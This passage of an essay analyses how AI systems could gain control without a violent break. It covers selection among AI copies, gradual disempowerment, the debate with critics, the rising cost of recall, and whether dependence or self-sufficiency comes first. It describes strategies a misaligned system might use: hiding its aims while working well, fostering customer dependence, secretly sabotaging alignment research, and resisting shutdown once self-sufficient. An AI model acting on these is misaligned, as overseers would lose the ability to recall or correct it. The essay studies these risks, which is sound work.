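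### Serving a buyer and serving people in general

Customers drop products that serve them badly, so competition gives developers a reason to make AI systems useful. But in Lo and Zhao's model, a copy's earnings already include what customers pay it, so the service that has to survive is separate from the service customers pay for. A self-directed copy can satisfy its buyers with an excellent product and still spend everything it earns on growth.

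A buyer has little reason to reward an AI system for anything beyond serving the buyer. A firm that uses an AI agent to flood its rivals with false complaints may be happy with the service. Hugging Face wasn't a customer in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it, so it couldn't respond by cancelling a purchase. Harm to outsiders costs the developer money only through the courts, regulators or public anger.

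The extra reward need not be large. In the model, selection favours service from every copy if

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*,

where *B* is what people add in normal cycles to the growth of a system they judge aligned. If service costs 10 percent and people judge correctly nine times in ten, a bonus of 12.5 percent is enough. A government could provide one through the contracts it awards. This seems a more promising route than rescue after rare disasters, but it depends on someone paying for benefits that go largely to others.

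Markets can fail even when people pay full price for what they want. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) imagine firms that buy machines run by AI. Each machine first makes some number of copies of itself, then uses its remaining capacity to make goods for people. The efficient machine makes exactly one copy, which replaces it.

If buyers could see exactly how each machine behaves, machines that made too many copies could become worthless. Firms would then give them less electricity, and they would not spread. But suppose buyers see only a slightly inaccurate count of the copies a machine's maker produced. A machine that makes 1.01 copies usually looks normal, so its copies get as much electricity as any others and slowly become more common.

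When the excess is small, the advantage of making extra copies grows faster than the risk of detection. Suppose errors in the count range up to 0.1 in either direction and become steadily rarer towards those extremes. A machine that makes 1.01 copies would be detected only 0.5 percent of the time. Even if buyers destroyed all its copies whenever that happened, it would still leave about 1.005 on average. A machine that made 1.05 copies would be detected 12.5 percent of the time and could die out under the same treatment.

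Ely and Szentes prove that, with any such inaccuracy, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. People can unplug machines at any time, but no firm has a reason to unplug one that looks normal.

The conclusion is too strong for real markets. Buyers in the model judge each machine by a single reading, but real buyers could combine records from thousands of copies of the same named version and then detect an excess of 1 percent. People in the model also can't rewrite the software. Still, the result shows a weakness in relying on customers, who may notice a large fault but keep paying for a small one that spreads.

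### Whether AI systems reproduce

In all these models, AI systems multiply according to what they earn or keep. In practice, an AI system like Claude doesn't finance its own copies. Its developer decides how many to run, mostly according to demand, and makes whatever changes it wants when training the next version. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that selection acts on AI systems through organisations in this way.

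The difference matters because selection by growth alone is slow. In three cases they simulated, in which human control had ended, AI populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to approach the level of service that selection favoured. Even at three months a cycle, 600 cycles last 150 years, and developers would have redesigned their systems many times by then. For now, what developers choose to build matters more than which copies multiply fastest. Mohseni likens this guided selection to domestication with people as the breeders, whereas Butler imagined the reverse. But breeders can select only for traits they notice, and companies have most reason to select for traits that sell.

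The insurance mechanism also assumes that copies of one lineage behave independently, so that some serve people while others don't, but copies of the same model often behave alike. If they all acted together, selection would favour service from all of them or from none. In the 5 percent example with perfect accuracy, service would then end once self-repair reached 16 percent of human capacity instead of 53 percent.

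People also don't usually decide copy by copy which systems to restore. The closest real case is the return of Claude Fable 5, which the US government allowed after Anthropic had fixed the reported flaw. Much as in the model, a shutdown affected every copy, and help afterwards was conditional on behaviour. But the whole product came back at once, and the government rather than customers made the decision, on grounds of public safety.

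The models would fit better if AI systems could own property and pay for their own computing power, as Salib and Goldstein propose. They may already fit AI systems with published weights somewhat better, because the spread of each version depends on who is willing to run it, and those people may care only about what it does for them.

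## The argument that integration makes a break unnecessary

Developers decide which AI systems multiply, and businesses and governments decide how much work to give them. If they hand over enough work, a misaligned system might never have to attack the economy it depends on, because people would already have put it in charge of most of what it aimed to control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail that people could lose control of their societies in this way. It assumes steady progress in AI rather than a sudden leap, and doesn't assume that any AI system wants power.

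### Why institutions serve people

A person in a rich city can buy coffee every morning because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. The customer can pay because someone else needs the customer's work. None of these people has to care about the others. Kulveit and colleagues think governments and cultures serve people for similar reasons.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they can't run without people's work and participation.
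2. AI can do more and more of what people now do.
3. Competition rewards firms and states that replace people.
4. As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them.
5. Losing influence over one institution makes it harder to correct the others.
6. So people could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

Institutions plausibly serve people because they depend on them, but this is hard to test because no society has ever run without people. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Dictators need people too, because soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has had a similar limit. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

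Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI may also take over the tasks people would move on to. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, predicts that workers will compete first with people who have AI assistants, and only later with AI agents working alone.

A firm whose staff check every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival whose staff don't, and may go out of business. A country that insists on human officers and officials may fall behind one that automates. Expectations can speed up automation. If students think AI will take over a profession, fewer train for it, which gives employers another reason to buy AI.

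Companies can do harm by using their money to influence governments and public opinion. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing both laws and attitudes to smoking, and firms that profit from replacing people could do the same. This could weaken two checks that people often hope for, governments protecting them from the market and public opinion restraining governments.

### From lost wages to a weaker political voice

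Suppose a government takes 30 percent of all income, whether from wages or from capital, which here includes AI systems. The figures in the table are invented, except for the wage share in the top row, which is roughly that of the United States.

| Stage | Total output | Wages | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Share of tax that comes from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI replaces many workers | 100 | 60 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
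| AI does much of the work | 200 | 60 | 18 | 42 | 30% |
| AI does nearly all of it | 400 | 20 | 6 | 114 | 5% |

In the middle row, workers as a group earn as much as before and the government has twice as much to spend, so people may not notice a loss. But the government now relies on workers for less than a third of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people can stay prosperous while their influence shrinks. In the bottom row, wages have fallen by two-thirds, and the government would lose only 5 percent of its revenue if every worker went on strike and the machines kept running.

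A government funded by taxes on wages has reason to pay for schools, because educated workers produce more and pay more tax. It also has reason to avoid angering workers, who could strike. The historian Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive partly because they needed their people's taxes and military service. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has more reason to please the companies that earn those profits. If AI also staffs its offices, police and army, the government can ignore protests that would once have brought it down.

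Voters might foresee this and demand that the government tax AI and pay everyone an income. That would keep people out of poverty, but they would then rely for money on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. A later government could cut the payments without losing revenue, and people who objected would have no work to withhold.

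The closest historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other natural resources instead of taxing its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. Those two countries are better evidence that people lose political voice than that they lose income.

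Norway is a counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Retired people also have a lot of political influence in many countries, although they no longer earn wages. Democratic institutions may therefore last long after most people's work has lost its value. But Norway still needs people to run its offices and police its streets, so it can't show what would happen if machines did that work too.

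### How a hostile system could gain without a break

Even without a hostile plan, people could lose control to AI systems that do what their users ask. A manager buys one because it is cheaper than staff, a minister because a rival country has one, and a lonely person because it is patient. Each may have made a sensible choice.

A misaligned system seeking control would need to do little except work well and hide its aims. The companies that sold it would lobby against restrictions for their own reasons. The system might also take a few small steps to make customers more dependent on it, for example by advising one to dismiss the staff who could do the job without it. Such advice would look like ordinary cost-cutting and might even be good for the customer.

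Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that a misaligned system's main route to power can be largely peaceful, for example selling goods and services that people value. He imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees don't care about helping anyone, but they will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. The scientists keep them in a laboratory at first. Then a pandemic comes and people want the vaccine, and politicians who refuse the chimpanzees' help lose to those who accept it. The chimpanzees gain influence because they are useful, even if everyone suspects they would seize power given the chance.

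When Claude does useful work, customers pay Anthropic, so selling services doesn't make Claude itself rich. It does gain wider use, access to other people's computers and accounts, and customers who would struggle without it and so have a reason to oppose a recall. Carlsmith considers cases in which people won't accept the losses involved in correcting a misaligned system and end up sharing power with it. He thinks their situation would probably already be dire, and he doubts it would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would keep seeking more power.

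### Whether ownership and votes would protect people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough online notes, makes the main case against Kulveit and colleagues. The critic accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between copies may hold those wages down, and governments could tax them at more than 50 percent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper proposing a kind of corporation for AI agents, adds that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI.

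Kulveit replied to the critic's notes that property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces the rules, so more would depend on the state staying on people's side. People can also lose control of income that is nominally theirs. Britain's tax office still bears the king's name, but he has almost no say over the money. Another commenter, answering on Kulveit's behalf, said that replacing wages with capital income matters because a worker who loses her savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

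That commenter also noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, which weakens the example, though ordinary investors still missed the company's early growth.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, compared today's owners to the English aristocracy. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. He added that kings went from absolute rulers to figureheads.

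A commenter on the critic's notes objected that kings lost power through violence or the fear of it. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly to avoid the same fate. The objection is a good one because it makes the monarchy's decline look more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual drift. The aristocrats are a better example of gradual drift, since many lost their dominance while keeping their estates. But they lost that dominance to other people, and they didn't end up destitute.

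The critic agrees that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. The few dozen people who run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies would want truthful AI advisers that would warn them of the danger. These leaders would also have few others to negotiate with. The critic guesses that a world in which developers have solved alignment and everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

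Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much leaders control. A president or chief executive often serves the institution more than it serves them, and he expects institutions to align their AI systems with the institution's interests. The critic asked why the leaders wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. That seems a fair question about a dictator or a founder who controls his company, but less so about a president whose officials and courts would resist an AI system loyal to him personally.

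The dispute makes less difference to whether the economy can serve as a base. If a small group keeps control, it alone decides whether to recall its AI systems. A misaligned system then has to satisfy or deceive only that group, and what everyone else wants matters much less.

The critic also tried to construct a convincing scenario in which everyone loses power. In it, about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs compete to develop AI. To keep up, people have to use AI systems that give them a little of the value they produce and divert more than 99 percent of it to the systems' own goals. Users prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and many decide that AI systems are entitled to pursue their own projects. Leaders have little selfish reason to stop this, because they don't expect to die as a result.

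The critic found this story coherent but unlikely, and it still requires somewhat misaligned AI systems. Developers could also set millions of AI researchers to work on fixing the misalignment, so it might not last unless those researchers secretly sabotaged the work. Kulveit disagrees that the danger depends on misalignment in the usual sense. He thinks people could lose control even to systems that do what their developers want and reconcile their developers' conflicting wishes tolerably well.

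### Whether a drift counts as takeover

"Takeover" may seem the wrong word for a process in which people choose every step and no AI system plans the result. The critic adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone doesn't meet this test, because people often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules or take the authority back. If a country lets AI run its tax office but could hire human tax officials again next year, its people have lost neither their influence nor the means of restoring it.

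Voluntary choices can add up to an unwanted result, as when fishing crews each catch a little more than last year and unintentionally empty the sea. But if none of the AI systems has aims of its own, people lose control without anyone else gaining it in the usual sense. This gradual loss of control becomes a takeover if systems with unintended goals end up making the important decisions, even if they did nothing to bring this about.

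### Whether poor people could pay for chips

If AI made most people poor, much of the money that pays for its chips would seem to disappear, and AI systems would lose part of their base.

But if wages fall and output doesn't, the lost wages become somebody else's income. In the bottom row of the table above, workers earn 20 out of 400, so owners and the government have most of the rest. If they spend it on data centres, chip factories will have plenty of orders even though most people can buy little. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which almost all economic activity serves AI operations. People might then be unable to afford food or land, because AI systems would outbid them for the resources.

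A misaligned system could still run into trouble if people become poor too early. Owners may put off building new factories if they don't expect anyone to buy the products. A long slump would then cut chip production while the system still needed people to make its chips. Unemployed voters might also demand restrictions on AI. A dependent system therefore does better if people stay prosperous while it spreads, as they do in the middle row of the table. Kulveit and colleagues present one simple model that follows this pattern, in which wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete.

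### Why people might resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects new technology to provoke political movements, counter-movements and perhaps serious conflict. People may also act on what they expect of AI before it happens, much as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by anticipating advanced AI.

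Resistance has precedents. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents contributed to large cutbacks in nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that people have refused to clone human beings, mainly for ethical reasons. He also cites climate change as a discouraging example, because the problem is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about climate change in the 1980s.

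Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems can own. But they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a measure costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others.

The developers' pauses in 2026 fit both views, since companies did stop when they were worried, but only for weeks. Public feeling can also lead people either to oppose AI or to defend it. Jedlička lists attachment to AI among the forces that could change its course, and the users who got GPT-4o restored were resisting its withdrawal. His criticism makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that people would resist in time or resist the right thing.

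### How much people already rely on AI

Evidence about reliance mostly shows how many people use AI, not how many need it. In mid-2025, fewer than one in ten American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Use was more common at software companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2025 that more than 30 percent of the code its engineers were submitting involved AI suggestions. AI use has grown since these figures were reported.

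Even a company that uses AI for most of its code might manage without it. In an experiment that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. The experiment covered only 16 programmers, and AI tools have improved a lot since then, so it is weak evidence of the benefit today. But it suggests that people are poor judges of how much they would lose without AI.

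Google's system for diagnosing faulty machines offers a more direct measure. If Google switched it off and went back to its old methods, downtime on machines with GPUs would presumably rise by about 22 percent, undoing the reduction the system achieved. That would be expensive but not disastrous, provided Google still had people who knew the old methods.

The pauses of 2026 also show that people can do without particular AI systems for a while. But other models kept running, so the pauses show only the effects of briefly losing the newest AI, and the effects of losing all AI remain untested.

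In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Most organisations recovered within days because technicians could repair the computers and the staff still knew their jobs. If an AI system had been doing those jobs for ten years, repairing the computers wouldn't be enough for them to recover.

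### How recall becomes too expensive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how relying on AI could lead to more reliance on it. Once AI sets the pace in a market, competitors and regulators need more AI to keep up. Eventually people can't remove it from essential infrastructure without risking collapse, much as they can't shut off a power grid without immense harm. Armies have the same problem, because one that gave up its AI could lose to one that hadn't.

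If fewer people train as accountants because they expect AI to do the work, the loss of skills also makes recalling the AI harder each year, even if it takes on no new tasks. Training replacements could take years, and someone would have to teach them.

What people can afford also depends on what they think they are preventing. Suppose a recall costs *C*, the system would do harm *H* if it turned out to be dangerous, and people think the chance of this is *q*. If the recall would prevent all the harm, it is worth the cost when

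*C* < *qH*.

If *H* is 1,000 and people think there is a 50 percent chance that the system is dangerous, they should accept a loss of up to 500 to recall it. At a 1 percent chance, they should accept no more than 10. Recalling a system that hides its aims can therefore stop being worthwhile long before recalling one that people have caught doing something alarming.

Stopping the use of an AI system is less disruptive if another system can take over its work, as other models did for Fable 5. But if all the leading systems shared a flaw, people would have no safe replacement. Switching to a rival system also doesn't reduce society's reliance on AI.

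### Which date comes first

A misaligned system that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive until it is self-sufficient. Integration into the economy protects the system once recalling it would do people too much harm. The table shows how these two changes combine.

| | AI still needs people | AI is self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **People can afford recall** | They can stop the system, and attacking them would endanger it | They have reason to stop the system, and it can survive without them |
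| **People cannot afford recall** | Each side would suffer badly without the other | People need the system, but it doesn't need them |

People can probably still afford recall today, and AI systems can't run without them.

Suppose recall becomes unaffordable first, say in 2032. A misaligned system would then be fairly safe from its developers while it still needed their help, much like a bank that a government won't allow to fail. It would have little reason to attack while it worked towards no longer needing people, because they would keep paying for its electricity and chips and building the robots that could eventually replace them.

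This period would last roughly four years on Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI and 44 years on Lee's median estimate. Lee's forecast is more reassuring about extermination, but it leaves far more time for gradual disempowerment.

People would still have options during those years. A slow recall might be feasible even if a sudden one would do too much damage. Hospitals could keep practising procedures that don't need AI, and governments could pay to train people in essential jobs and require important customers to be able to switch between AI systems. These measures would reduce the damage from a future recall, perhaps enough to make it feasible again. A hostile system could oppose them without lying, by pointing out how much they cost.

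If AI systems become self-sufficient before people depend on them, the hostage argument fails. A company might build automated mines, chip factories and power stations in one region while people still run most of the world's hospitals and governments. The rest of the world could live without the region's AI systems and might order the company to shut them down. A misaligned system would then have a reason to resist, and it would no longer need the people it was fighting. This is close to the original conquest analogy, because the system would have its own base and opponents who could still hurt it.

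People would have the best chance of stopping such a system while it still lacked part of the industry it needed, so they would have to watch mines and factories as well as the behaviour of AI models. Robots and power stations are hard to hide, and a company proud of them would have no reason to try, but a government might see only a successful investment.

Withdrawing AI systems will probably become too harmful to the economy before those systems can sustain themselves without people. Reliance can spread through offices as quickly as companies buy software, while self-sufficiency also requires robots that can mine, build and repair. An industrial base large enough to make its own chips would probably also sell a lot to people, who would come to rely on it as it grew. AI could still become self-sufficient first if governments kept essential services independent of it, or if a system needed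 much less industry to survive than people now think.

The dates may also differ between countries. A country that relied heavily on AI might refuse to join a recall that its neighbours could withstand. If it had its own copies of the system and enough chips and power to run them, the system would survive even if the neighbours switched theirs off.
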